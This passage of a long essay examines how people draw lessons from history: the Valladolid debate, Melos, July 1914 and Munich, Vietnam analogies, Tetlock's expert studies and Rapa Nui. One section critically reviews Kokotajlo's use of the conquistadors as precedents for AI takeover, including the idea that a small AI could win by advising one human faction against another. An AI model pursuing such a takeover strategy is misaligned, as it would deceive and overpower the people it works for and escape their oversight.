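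Better evidence on these points would probably not have ended the debate, because neither man's conclusion depended on the facts he fought hard over. Sepúlveda condemned the abuses, but he held that crimes by individual soldiers did not show that the war itself was unjust. Las Casas wrote that his case would stand even if human sacrifice had been widespread, because preaching could end it without war.

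Some of their disagreements were about causes. To show that peaceful preaching worked, Las Casas described a province in Guatemala that he and other Dominicans had converted without soldiers, and which the king renamed Verapaz, "true peace". Sepúlveda countered with the case of Luis de Cáncer, a friar from the same mission, whom Indians killed in Florida in 1549. Las Casas blamed the sailors for putting Cáncer ashore where four armed Spanish fleets had already landed. The people there, he said, could not have known that this Spaniard was different. His explanation is plausible, but it also lets him keep his theory despite the one clear failure on record. His claim that Spanish violence caused all twenty million deaths was weaker. A modern introduction to his *In Defense of the Indians* attributes the deaths of millions to war and disease together.

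Sepúlveda and Las Casas disagreed about more than the number of human sacrifices. Both accepted that some Indians practised human sacrifice and that their societies approved of it. For Sepúlveda, this approval made the whole nation guilty. Everyone sins, so he needed a test that would condemn the Indians and spare the Spaniards. As DeLong explains in *Disrupting the Discourse of Conquest*, he proposed that a nation breaks natural law when it publicly approves a mortal sin, not merely when some of its members commit one. By this test, murders by Spanish soldiers did not make Spain guilty, because Spain did not publicly approve of murder.

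Las Casas took the same public approval as an excuse. In the eleventh reply, he argued that people know by natural reason that they owe God everything, and that nearly every ancient nation, including the Romans, the Gauls and the early Spaniards, had concluded that this could include human lives. Ordinary people, he said, have reasonable grounds for holding a belief, even a false one, if those their nation considers wisest endorse it. They are also bound to follow their conscience even when it is mistaken. He concluded that the Indians had a duty to defend their gods, and that no human judge could justly punish them for it. He thought that their error was sincere and that sincere error gave no one a right to make war, though he did not think that human sacrifice was harmless or that it would save anyone from hell. No discovery about Aztec temples could have decided between his rule and Sepúlveda's.

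### The outcome

The judges never reached a collective decision. DeLong quotes the historian Lewis Hanke, who found that both men claimed to have won. Las Casas later wrote that the decision had favoured him but that officials had carried out the resulting measures badly. Sepúlveda told a friend that all the judges except one theologian thought it right to bring the Indians under Christian rule.

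Sepúlveda did lose the fight over publication. The universities of Salamanca and Alcalá had already condemned his book on the justice of the wars, and Philip II, Charles's successor, banned its circulation. The debate's effect on colonial law is harder to establish. Alvira and Cruz Prados describe Valladolid as one of many such meetings held since 1504. Over that time, in their account, Spanish law moved unevenly away from armed conquest, until the Ordinances of 1573 established a peaceful system of expansion. That shift is consistent with Las Casas's argument, but also with those of earlier critics such as the theologian Francisco de Vitoria, who had gone further than either speaker and denied that the papal bull gave Spain any right to rule. The ordinances could also change only so much, because by 1573 Spain had held Mexico for half a century and had put down the last Inca resistance in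 Peru the year before.

### Melos as a law of power and as a warning

Las Casas accused Sepúlveda of basing the crown's title on superior force alone, as tyrants always had. The charge was unfair, because Sepúlveda had argued from justice, and the debate itself assumed that an unjust war had to stop. At Melos, by contrast, the Athenian envoys had ruled out justice as a topic, so the dialogue in the fifth book of Thucydides is almost entirely about what will happen and what is expedient.

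Readers who treat the dialogue as a statement of how power works can cite the Athenian envoys, who say it is a law of nature that men rule wherever they can. The envoys add that Athens did not make this law and that the Melians would act the same way if they had the same strength. They also predict that Sparta will not risk a sea crossing to help, and no Spartan force comes. Thucydides reports the fate of the Melians in a single sentence and does not condemn it.

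The case for reading the dialogue as a warning depends more on its place in the history. The Melians, barred from appealing to justice, argue that fair treatment is in Athens's interest too, because if Athens ever falls, others will make an example of it. The Athenians lecture them on the danger of trusting to hope. The next book opens in the same winter with the Athenians resolving to conquer Sicily, although most of them don't know how large the island is. The expedition ends with the destruction of the whole force, and few of the men return.

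Thucydides never writes that the attack on Melos caused the disaster in Sicily, though his arrangement of the events may suggest it. In the second book, he explains the Athenian defeat in his own voice, blaming leaders who put private ambition first and quarrelled at home while the army was abroad. The Melians' forecast did not come true either. The Athenian envoys had told them that Sparta would be less dangerous to a beaten Athens than Athens' own rebellious subjects. According to Xenophon, who continued Thucydides' history, the Athenians of 404 BCE expected to suffer what they had done to Melos, and some of Sparta's allies wanted to destroy Athens, but Sparta refused.

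The warning, like Patrick's lesson from Athens, appeals only to a strong state's interest in its own survival. Only a reader who thinks the strong may do whatever they regularly do would take the envoys' law as permission.

### The conquistadors as a forecast

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses the Spanish conquest to ask how small a force can seize a large part of the world, without drawing a norm from it. He is interested in artificial intelligence, particularly the belief that an AI system could take over only if it first became far more powerful than everyone else. He writes that he is not a historian, and that by calling the conquistadors successful he means they achieved their goals, "not that what they achieved was good".

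Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and controlled the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, against opponents who sometimes had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo thinks that better weapons explain only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He attributes the rest to the Europeans' greater experience of this kind of war and diplomacy, but calls this a non-expert guess. From the three cases he concludes that a small group can occasionally win with few resources, a modest advantage in technology and cunning, little initial knowledge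 and serious divisions in its own ranks. He argues that this makes a takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances less implausible than people sometimes think.

Historians have objected for decades to the picture of a handful of Spaniards overthrowing empires. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), a well-known example, gives much of the credit to disease and native allies. Smallpox reached Mexico during the war and killed many people on every side, and Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. When commenters raised this point, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He later withdrew the limit after reading three long histories, without explaining there what in them had persuaded him. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

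His best answer to the objection is Afonso, who succeeded without a plague. But Afonso took ports and did not try to conquer the empires behind them. Both cases in which a small force brought down an empire also involved an epidemic, so they can't show how often a small force would succeed without one.

Kokotajlo partly raises the objection about allies himself. By his figures, Cortés attacked the Aztec capital in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, or at least 80 allies for every Spaniard. Many of them came from Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, and for them this was a local war in which foreigners helped. Kokotajlo treats recruiting allies as how a small force wins, and suggests that an AI might win the same way by advising one human faction against another. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the forecast depend on finding a divided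 opponent and allies who misjudge their partner. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with the Tlaxcalans and their other allies.

His selection of cases is also a problem. The expeditions of Ponce de León, Narváez and de Soto in Florida all failed between 1521 and 1543, yet he argues that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes". Any estimate of how often such ventures succeed has to include these failures.

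Each of these objections bears on how likely a takeover is and under what conditions. If smallpox was the main cause of the conquest of Mexico, the precedent is weaker evidence about AI, and if diplomacy was, the precedent is stronger. Neither finding changes whether the conquest was wrong or whether anyone ought to prevent another one. Most readers of the essay will add their own judgment that a takeover would be terrible, and will take the forecast as a reason for precautions. A would-be conqueror could accept the same forecast and be encouraged by it. Kokotajlo presumes that Pizarro did something similar, since Pizarro seems to have learned from Cortés's success in Mexico. Cortés had taken the emperor hostage there, and Pizarro did the same in Peru.

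## War: the opposite lessons of July 1914 and Munich 1938

Leaders in an international crisis have to act on a forecast, not just make one, as Kokotajlo did with the conquistadors. Since the Second World War, they have often taken guidance from the crises of July 1914 and Munich 1938, which seem to teach opposite lessons.

In June 1914 a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary, with a promise of German support, sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war five days later. Russia mobilised its army in support of Serbia. Germany then declared war on Russia and France and invaded Belgium, and Britain entered the war on 4 August. About nine million soldiers died. Many people concluded afterwards that threats and military preparations had produced a war that no government wanted.

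In September 1938 Hitler threatened to attack Czechoslovakia over the Sudetenland, a border region where most people spoke German. At a conference in Munich, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain and the French premier Édouard Daladier agreed, without Czechoslovakia at the talks, that Germany could have it. Less than six months later German troops occupied Prague, and in September 1939 Hitler invaded Poland. The usual lesson is that concessions invite aggression. Chamberlain's generation had lived through 1914 and dreaded a repetition, so the lesson of Munich is partly about the results of acting on the lesson of 1914.

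President Kennedy encountered both lessons during the Cuban missile crisis. He had recently read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's account of how the First World War began, and he told his brother Robert that he didn't want anyone to write a similar book about October 1962. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, wanted to bomb the missile sites and told Kennedy that a blockade would be almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich.

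### Spirals and deterrence

The political scientist Robert Jervis generalized the two lessons in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In a later essay, he traced his interest to the early Cold War and described deterrence and the spiral model as "explanations of and prescriptions for conflict".

In the spiral model, the opponent mainly wants security. One state threatens it or builds up forces against it, expecting it to give way, but the opponent becomes frightened and more willing to fight. The first state decides that its threat was too mild and makes a stronger one, and two states with only minor differences can end up at war. Under this model, conciliation is the better policy. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching note *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* explains such spirals psychologically. Governments underestimate how aggressive their own conduct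 is, believe that circumstances forced it on them, and assume that the other side knows this. When the other side reacts with hostility, they see it as unprovoked malice.

In the deterrence model, the opponent wants to expand and is testing how far it can go. A state makes a concession, expecting gratitude or at least quiet. The opponent concludes that its threats worked and makes more of them. When the conceding state finally decides to resist, the opponent doesn't believe it, goes too far and starts a war. The model implies that a state should stand firm. Hitler's conduct fits this fairly well. According to notes of a speech he gave his commanders ten days before he invaded Poland, he called his enemies little worms and said he had seen them at Munich.

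Both models explain war by a mistake about how the other side will respond, and both treat an unnecessary war as a disaster. They differ over a descriptive question, what the opponent wants. According to Poast's *To understand international politics, you need to "think about thinking"* (2021), Jervis held that both models are needed to explain the world wars, and that the key was why leaders perceive themselves to be in one situation or the other, and whether they are right. Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* (1982) gives a simpler reason a threat can fail, which is that the two sides disagree about how much the threatened punishment would hurt or how likely it is.

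According to the teaching note, concessions are more dangerous when the opponent is an aggressor and knows it, has an illegitimate claim, is strong, or demands something that would help it take more. Most of these conditions count against the Munich agreement. Hitler knew what he intended, Germany was strong, and the Sudetenland contained much of Czechoslovakia's line of border fortifications. But many people in Britain thought the Sudeten Germans had a fair claim to join Germany. Whether a claim is legitimate is a normative question, even though the checklist looks purely practical. The note partly avoids this difficulty by also including whether the opponent *believes* its claim is legitimate, which a historian could in principle determine from documents.

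July 1914 may not have been a spiral. In 1961 the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had knowingly risked a general war in order to dominate Europe. His evidence included a programme of annexations from September 1914. If he was right, the crisis looks more like a failure of deterrence, and Britain's error may have been to warn Germany too late. Critics replied that a list of war aims from September shows little about what anyone wanted in July. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) revived the view that every government contributed to the war and none planned it. Historians have had most of the surviving documents for decades, but they still disagree about whether July 1914, the standard example of a spiral, fits the spiral model or the deterrence model.

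The lesson of Munich depends on what would have happened if Britain and France had refused Hitler's demands. Hitler might have backed down, or his own generals might have overthrown him, as a few of them were plotting to do. Or the war might have started a year earlier, with Britain's air defences less ready but the Czechoslovak army on its side. Someone who thinks Hitler would have fought anyway can find the agreement shameful and still doubt that firmness would have kept the peace.

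A model can also contain a value judgment that its author doesn't notice. One contributor to *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* recalls Jervis complaining that historians, unlike political scientists, let moral judgments affect their research. Jervis favoured defensive realism, whose proponents think that states usually gain more safety from restraint than from expansion. The contributor used to tease him that it was "a sly but ultimately normative reaction to the Vietnam War". The joke is weak evidence, but Jervis himself called his models prescriptions.

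### When to stand firm

Anyone choosing between the two policies, including a language model playing a leader in a simulated crisis, needs to know how confident to be that the opponent is an aggressor before standing firm. Let *p* be the probability that the opponent is an aggressor, and 1 − *p* the probability that it only wants security. Let *Ca* be the extra harm from yielding to an aggressor, and *Cs* the extra harm from confronting a state that only wants security, each compared with choosing the right policy.

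Yielding is a mistake only if the opponent is an aggressor, so its expected cost is *p* × *Ca*. Standing firm is a mistake only if the opponent wants security, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *Cs*. Standing firm is better when *p* × *Ca* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *Cs*, which rearranges to

*p* > *Cs* / (*Ca* + *Cs*).

Suppose two advisers agree that yielding to an aggressor would do 10 units of harm. One puts the harm from a needless confrontation at 6, so she favors standing firm if the chance that the opponent is an aggressor is above 6/16, or 0.375. The other puts it at 30, perhaps because he is thinking of nuclear weapons, so his threshold is 30/40, or 0.75. They have read the same histories and intelligence reports, and both think the chance that the opponent is an aggressor is 0.5. For her, the expected harm is 5 from yielding and 3 from standing firm, so she recommends standing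 firm. For him, the figures are 5 and 15, so he recommends a concession.

More evidence could lead them to choose the same policy without either changing their view of how bad each mistake is. If a captured document raised *p* to 0.8, both would stand firm, and if it lowered *p* to 0.3, both would concede. History can therefore settle a policy argument between people with different values if it moves *p* outside the range between their thresholds. Inside that range, they can agree completely about the opponent and still give opposite advice.

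The difference between 6 and 30 may be partly factual, since the advisers may disagree about how likely a confrontation is to lead to war. But suppose they agree that a confrontation has a one in ten chance of starting a war that would kill a million people, most of them foreigners. An adviser who counts every life equally will judge the war to be much worse than one who counts only fellow citizens, and neither can learn from the facts of 1914 whose lives to count. The formula also assumes that a state should choose the policy with the lowest expected loss. A reader who thinks Britain had no right to give away part of another country would reject the Munich agreement whatever the value of *p*.

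It is also hard to estimate *p* from history. Counting 1914 as one spiral and 1938 as one failure of deterrence would give a worthless estimate of one half, because people remember both crises for how badly they ended. Scholars study wars more than peace. A concession that satisfied the other side, or a warning that worked, is less likely to become famous, so a reader who relies on famous cases will have little idea how often either policy succeeds.

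### How leaders pick a precedent

In *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), the historian Ernest May examined how American officials had used history. RealClearWorld's *What If We Are Wrong?* (2021) quotes his two main findings, that makers of foreign policy are often influenced by beliefs about what history teaches, and that they "ordinarily use history badly". They tended to assume that a new event would go the same way as a recent one. May thought they seized on the first comparison that came to mind and seldom looked for another or asked how the first might mislead them.

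Korea in June 1950 was one of May's cases. American military planners had already decided that South Korea was not worth a major war, but President Truman reversed that judgment within days of the North Korean invasion. He later recalled that on the flight back to Washington he thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, where the democracies had failed to stop aggression in the 1930s. Truman may have remembered his reasoning as neater than it was. The speed of the reversal is better evidence for May's claim, since Korea's strategic value had not changed that week.

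Officials also cite history to sell policies they have already chosen. History & Policy (2016) lists marketing among the ways American officials use the past, along with gaining perspective and making strange problems feel familiar. Lyndon Johnson's talk of firmness over Cuba may have been marketing of this kind. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong set out to determine whether history shaped the decisions that took the United States into a full-scale war in Vietnam or only helped to sell them.

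Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used interviews with senior officials and newly declassified documents. Private records matter here because an official has less reason to speak for effect in a closed meeting than in a speech. In 1965 Johnson had several options, from withdrawal to very heavy bombing, and he chose to increase the bombing and the number of troops step by step. Khong asked whether the comparisons officials made could explain why they preferred that option to the others, which is harder than explaining why Johnson intervened.

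He argued that an analogy performs six tasks for a leader. It defines the situation, shows how much is at stake and suggests what to do. It also helps the leader judge whether each option will succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries. Five of these tasks concern facts or practical advice, although the stakes depend partly on values. Judging whether an option is right also requires a moral norm, which the analogy can supply. A leader who calls a negotiation "another Munich" adopts the verdict on Chamberlain along with the comparison, and so accepts a norm before anyone has stated it.

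Khong found that three analogies mattered most. One of them, Munich, made the stakes seem higher. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) quotes a note Johnson wrote to himself while he was deciding: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." Henry Cabot Lodge, about to return to Saigon as ambassador, made the same comparison at a July 1965 meeting. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend of Johnson's, repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich, but did not persuade him.

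Korea did more than Munich to shape the choice of policy. It made the war in Vietnam look like an invasion of the South by the North, and it suggested that American troops could save the South, as they had saved South Korea in 1950. But China had entered the Korean War when American forces advanced towards its border, so Johnson and his advisers wanted to avoid any step large enough to bring China in again. This explains why they preferred to escalate gradually, whereas a leader who thought only of Munich might have used as much force as possible.

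George Ball, the under secretary of state, preferred a comparison with the French war in Vietnam, which had ended in 1954 with the surrender of the garrison at Dien Bien Phu. He used it to predict that a Western army would fail against the same enemy on the same ground. Ball also attacked the comparison with Korea. He pointed out that the United States had fought there with a United Nations mandate and the support of dozens of countries, defending a reasonably stable South Korean government against an open invasion. South Vietnam, by contrast, had a weak government and faced a rebellion. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, questioned the French analogy in a memorandum. He argued that France had been a colonial power fighting an unpopular war with a divided public, and that the United States was in a different position.

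Khong's evidence makes it hard to believe that the analogies were only rhetoric. It is less decisive about whether the analogy or the policy preference came first. An official who already wanted to fight could find the Korean analogy persuasive for that reason, even in private, just as Ball could find Dien Bien Phu persuasive because he already opposed escalation. Drawing on psychology, Khong answers that people tend to pick a precedent that is recent or resembles the new case on the surface, then interpret new information to fit it. On that account, a leader can reason sincerely from an analogy and still reason badly. By the time of the Gulf War, Vietnam, itself partly a product of the lesson of Munich, had become a precedent too. FPRI (2016), an American research institute, finds the analogies of Munich and Vietnam everywhere in George H. W. Bush's approach to the crisis of 1990–91.

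### What experts accept about the roads not taken

Specialists may draw better lessons from history than presidents, who are busy and mostly not historians. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this in studies published from 1998 onwards. He first measured how strongly experts on history and world politics believed in certain general theories. One was neorealist balancing, the idea that states join forces against any state that threatens to become too powerful. It implies that Hitler was more or less bound to lose.

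Tetlock then gave the experts counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if a past event had gone differently. Two of them would count against the balancing theory if true. In one, Germany wins the Battle of Britain because Göring keeps attacking British airbases and radar stations. In the other, the Soviet Union collapses because the German army makes better use of local hatred of Stalin. For each, the experts rated whether the starting event could have happened, whether it would have had the stated result, and whether that result would have changed history much in the long run.

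Experts who believed a theory were more sceptical than less committed experts of counterfactuals that threatened it, and they objected more at all three points. Their least common objection was that the starting event could not have happened. Most often, they accepted the change but said it would have made little difference in the end. That defence is the hardest to test, because archives hold no record of the long-run effects of an event that never happened.

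This could be reasonable, because if balancing really does govern world politics, its supporters are right to doubt stories in which it fails. Tetlock allowed for that, but he also measured the experts' need for closure, a liking for quick and definite answers, and found that those who scored high used the defences more. Tetlock's *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* reports other experiments, which presented experts with imaginary archival discoveries that supported or undermined their view of a counterfactual. The experts found ways to discount the evidence they disliked, and few changed their minds.

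Forecasts gave a sharper test because experts could compare them with the outcome. Tetlock asked experts for predictions about world politics and returned to them once the results were known. On a scale with a maximum of 9, experts whose forecasts had come true rated their confidence in their original reading of the situation at 6.5 to 7.6 on average, depending on the topic. Those whose forecasts had failed averaged 6.3 to 7.1. Some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to become more authoritarian after 1988 said they were nearly right because the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. That may be true, but the experts who defended their failed forecasts most strongly were also the ones who did not lower their confidence. If people are almost as confident after failure as after success, they will learn very slowly from history.

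*Challenges to Creative Thinking* studied how American military officers reason about crises. Most officers relied on realpolitik, but more than a third justified their decisions with liberal theories or moral reasoning. The theory an officer expressed was correlated with whether they recommended standing firm or a limited military strike. The correlation does not show whether the theory led to the recommendation or the officer chose a theory to justify it.

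Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow also used the Cuban missile crisis to look for a way to loosen such convictions. They asked experts to estimate, for each day of the crisis, the probability that it would end peacefully or violently. A group of 34 experts first broke the violent endings into more specific possibilities, such as fighting that stayed in the Caribbean or spread beyond it, with fewer or more than 100 casualties, and with or without nuclear weapons. These experts thought a violent ending remained possible for longer. But the exercise could also distort their judgment, because detailed stories seem more likely than they are. The experts with a low need for closure, who changed their estimates most, were also the most prone to give inconsistent probabilities.

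The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Tetlock and Counter-factual History* that some counterfactuals are easy. He argues that incidents shocking enough to start a major war are very rare, so without the one in 1914 the war probably would not have happened. This is sensible if the war was an accident. But a follower of Fischer, who thinks Germany's leaders were looking for an opportunity, will expect them to have found another one. So we have to choose between these two accounts of July 1914 before we can call the counterfactual easy.

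Historians could at least test such accounts on evidence that nobody has yet seen. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg, Tetlock and colleagues (2025) propose that historians write down what they expect a closed archive to contain, and how confident they are, before it opens. They also suggest tournaments in which experts predict the contents of newly released documents that the organisers have already read. The model is Tetlock's earlier work, which collected nearly 30,000 political forecasts. Experts who explained everything by one big idea did no better than random guessing, while those who drew on many ideas did modestly better. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this holds for guesses about the past. The method may have come too late for 1914, because an air raid in April 1945 destroyed most of the Prussian army's archive at Potsdam.

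### Comparing likenesses and differences

May wanted leaders to use history better rather than ignore it. He and the political scientist Richard Neustadt, who had advised Truman and Kennedy, taught a course at Harvard on how to do this and published their method as *Thinking in Time* (1986). They assumed that officials would use analogies whatever anyone told them, and tried to keep the first analogy that came to mind from dominating the officials' thinking.

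Neustadt and May's method begins with officials sorting their beliefs about the present situation into what is known, unclear or presumed. When someone offers a precedent, the officials write down how it is like the present and how it differs. Neustadt and May also recommend asking officials how much of their own money they would bet on a presumption, and what new information would make them give it up. These steps are quick enough for officials who may have only an afternoon to decide.

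Applied to Vietnam in 1965, the list for Korea would have had a communist North and a non-communist South under similarities, and the points that Ball raised under differences. The list for Munich would have shown that North Vietnam was a small, poor country, while Germany in 1938 was one of the strongest in Europe. A president who read both lists could still have chosen to fight, but he would have had less reason to expect another Korea.

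The method helps most with the step from causes to a forecast, which can fail if the new case differs from the old one in some way that matters. Sorting the known from the presumed also helps with the facts of the present crisis. The method helps less with the step from facts to causes, since a list of likenesses to July 1914 is of little use to officials who are wrong about why that war began. In the threshold example, the lists could improve an adviser's estimate of *p*, and perhaps of how a confrontation would unfold. They can't determine how many foreign lives she should weigh against an ally's independence, although they may help her see that she has to decide.

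There is little evidence that the method changes decisions. Neustadt and May worked from case histories whose outcomes they knew, and they didn't compare officials who used the lists with officials who didn't. The record of 1965 is also a little discouraging, because Ball and Bundy each used the technique on the analogy he wanted to defeat. Ball listed differences between Vietnam and Korea, and Bundy listed differences between the American and French positions.

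## Collapse and cooperation: Easter Island and shared pastures

People also use precedents to decide how to treat forests, fisheries and pastures. One of the best known is Easter Island, which its people call Rapa Nui. It covers about 164 square kilometres in the southeastern Pacific, more than 1,900 kilometres from the nearest inhabited island. Polynesians had settled it by about 1250 and later carved hundreds of giant stone statues. When the Dutch captain Jacob Roggeveen arrived in 1722, he found a nearly treeless grassland. Eighteenth-century visitors estimated that only 1,500 to 3,000 people lived there.

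### Diamond's warning

The American scientist Jared Diamond, in *Easter's End* (1995), argued that the islanders had ruined themselves. Pollen in the island's swamps showed that a palm forest had grown there for at least 30,000 years before people came and disappeared in the fifteenth century. Old rubbish heaps contained the bones of seabirds, at least six species of land bird, and porpoises, which hunters must have harpooned far out at sea from large canoes. Porpoise bones disappeared from the heaps around 1500, and every native land bird became extinct.

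Diamond reconstructed a chain of causes from this evidence. A growing population cut down trees to clear gardens, burn as fuel, build canoes and move the statues. As the trees disappeared, the soil eroded, crop yields fell, and people could no longer build the canoes they needed to hunt porpoises. Hunger led to war between clans and to cannibalism. By around 1700, he wrote, the population had begun a crash that would leave it at between a quarter and a tenth of its former size. He put the peak population at about 15,000 in a later essay for The New York Review of Books.

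Diamond meant the story as a warning. A later article in Discover quotes his conclusion that "Easter Island is Earth writ small", meaning that humanity has nowhere else to go either. He imagined carvers, officials and chiefs overruling anyone who objected to cutting down the trees, because their own jobs depended on it, and compared them to loggers in the American Northwest. In *Cocooned by privilege but driving on the edge*, Diamond (2005) wrote that one lesson of past collapses is to take environmental and population problems seriously.

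### Whether the population crashed

The archaeologist Terry Hunt (2007) replied that deforestation neither caused a population collapse nor coincided with one, and that the popular account relied on contradictory oral histories. Hunt and Lipo (2009), in *Revisiting Rapa Nui (Easter Island) "Ecocide"*, agreed that the island had suffered an ecological catastrophe, but placed the human collapse after European contact and blamed it on disease and slave trading. This collapse is well documented. In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders, smallpox followed, and the population fell to about 110.

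The dispute is therefore about what happened before 1722, a period with no population counts. The few thousand people Europeans met could have been survivors of a population of 15,000 or members of one that had never been much larger than what the Europeans saw. For a long time the evidence fitted both accounts.

The best new evidence comes from DNA. In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024), Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains collectors had taken to a museum in Paris. These people probably lived after the supposed collapse but before the slave raids, so their DNA should carry traces of any collapse but not of the raids.

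The method estimates past population size from how often genetic variants occur together on a chromosome. In a small population people share many ancestors, so variants at different places on a chromosome occur together more often than in a large one. Each generation reshuffles the chromosomes, which weakens the associations between distant variants faster than those between close ones. Associations between distant variants therefore reflect the population's recent size, while those between close variants reflect its size long ago. In the Rapa Nui genomes, the estimated size reached its lowest point about 28 generations before these people were born, when few people had yet settled the island, and then rose steadily.

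More than one history could produce a similar curve, so Moreno-Mayar and colleagues also simulated populations that shrank at settlement and again later, varying the date and severity of the second crash. The real genomes best matched simulations with no second crash. They did not match histories in which only 10 to 50 per cent of the population survived, a range that includes everything Diamond had proposed. The method can't give a headcount, and a milder decline, such as the loss of a quarter of the population, would be harder to rule out. The researchers also stress that their data cannot directly measure the damage people did to the island's environment.

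Other researchers tried to work out how many people the island could feed. The islanders spread stones over some of their fields to shelter the crops, keep moisture in the soil and add minerals. An earlier satellite survey had estimated that these rock gardens covered between 4.9 and 21.1 square kilometres, and others had used its results to argue for a population of up to about 17,000. In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024) trained a computer model on gardens and other ground they had identified on foot. They applied it to infrared satellite images that distinguish minerals and moisture better than the earlier images did, and removed obvious errors by hand. They found only 0.76 square kilometres of gardens. The earlier survey had counted some roads and lava flows as gardens.

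Davis and colleagues calculated that sweet potatoes from these gardens could have fed at most 3,901 people, and about 2,000 on average across different assumptions about soil and farming. Adding half as much again for seafood and other crops gave about 3,000, which matches the early European estimates. But the calculation appears to use 760 hectares of gardens by mistake, since the mapped area of 0.76 square kilometres is only 76 hectares. With 76 hectares, the maximum falls to about 390 people, far fewer than Europeans saw. If the mapped area is right, most of the islanders' food must have come from somewhere else, and the size of the gardens is weak evidence of how many people lived there. The survey still weakens the case for 17,000, which relied on much larger gardens, but it does not independently support 3,000. Some gardens may also have disappeared under modern farms and buildings.

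Radiocarbon dates have given less decisive results. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, still described a collapse. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021) found fairly steady growth until after Europeans arrived. It had too few dates to distinguish between four models of how climate and forest loss had affected the population, but none of the fitted models included a collapse before contact. The genomes are stronger evidence, and they also suggest that there was no collapse before contact.

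### Drought, rats and trees

If most of the islanders didn't die, something else must explain why they built fewer monuments. Stein, Curtin and colleagues reconstructed past rainfall from hydrogen isotopes in leaf waxes from two of the island's wetlands (*Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction*, 2025). They estimate that for well over a century from about 1550, the island received 600 to 800 mm less rain a year than before. Today's average is about 1,100 mm. The drought began as the islanders were building fewer stone platforms for their statues, and before chiefs began to win power through ritual athletic contests. The timing makes drought a plausible cause of these changes, but doesn't show how much it contributed.

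Researchers have also revised the account of the island's deforestation. Hunt and Lipo (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui*, built a model in which rats prevent the palms from regenerating if they eat 95 per cent of the seeds. According to Archaeology's *Invasive Rats May Have Contributed to Deforestation of Rapa Nui* (2025), a single pair of rats could have had more than 11 million descendants within 50 years, on an island with about 15 million palms. Diamond had already reported in 1995 that rats had gnawed every palm nut archaeologists had found. Both sides think people and rats destroyed the forest together, but they disagree about how much each contributed.

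They disagree more sharply about whether losing the palms mattered. In Binghamton University's *Rats played major role in Easter Island's deforestation, study reveals*, Lipo argues that the loss was sad but "wasn't a disaster for the people". He says the islanders grew their food on cleared land and that palm trunks are no use for canoes. This does not explain the missing porpoises, because Diamond had also listed two other vanished trees that Polynesians elsewhere used for canoes. But even if the islanders did lose their boats and a favourite food, that would be a much smaller loss than three-quarters of their population.

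### What is left of the lesson

In *What really happened on Easter Island?*, an overview from August 2026, Marshall concludes that the story of self-inflicted collapse is increasingly hard to defend. If there was no crash, Rapa Nui is no longer evidence that a society which destroys its forest will starve. It may even be evidence that such a society can adapt, at least if it can find another way to farm.

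The loss of the forest and the birds remains well established. A reader who thinks species matter for their own sake will call that loss a disaster however many islanders survived. Lipo's verdict depends on counting only the effects on people.

The duty to conserve resources rests on a norm, that people should not deprive their descendants of what they will need, and on evidence from many places that overuse can do this, so it does not depend on what happened on Rapa Nui. Canada closed the cod fishery off Newfoundland in 1992 after overfishing had reduced one of the world's richest stocks to a small fraction of its former size. Someone who rejected the norm could accept all this evidence and keep fishing. Similarly, a language model would not learn the norm from a corpus of ecological facts alone.

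The new facts directly overturned one moral judgment. If the crash never happened, nobody can be blamed for it. Eyre (2026) makes this point about the islanders in *Rapa Nui's Ruin Wasn't 'Ecocide.' Stop Blaming The Victims*, and also accuses the colonisers who destroyed the population of convincing the world that it had destroyed itself. Moreno-Mayar, in a statement from the University of Copenhagen (2024), likewise calls the theory part of a "colonial narrative". Whether colonial attitudes made the theory popular is a separate historical question that can't be answered from the genomes.

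Others have drawn different lessons from the same revision. When Hunt published an early version of his argument in 2006, opponents of environmentalism seized on it, according to Salon's *Are we not rats?* (2006). They took the island's survival as a reason to worry less about the environment. Davis and colleagues instead present Rapa Nui as a prime example of sustainable living with few resources.

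### Hardin's pasture

DiNapoli, Lipo and Hunt called a 2021 paper about the island "Triumph of the Commons". The title is a reply to "The Tragedy of the Commons", a 1968 essay by the American ecologist Garrett Hardin. Hardin imagined a pasture open to every herder and argued that each herder gains by adding animals even when the pasture is full, because the herder keeps all the profit from an extra animal but shares the damage with everyone else.

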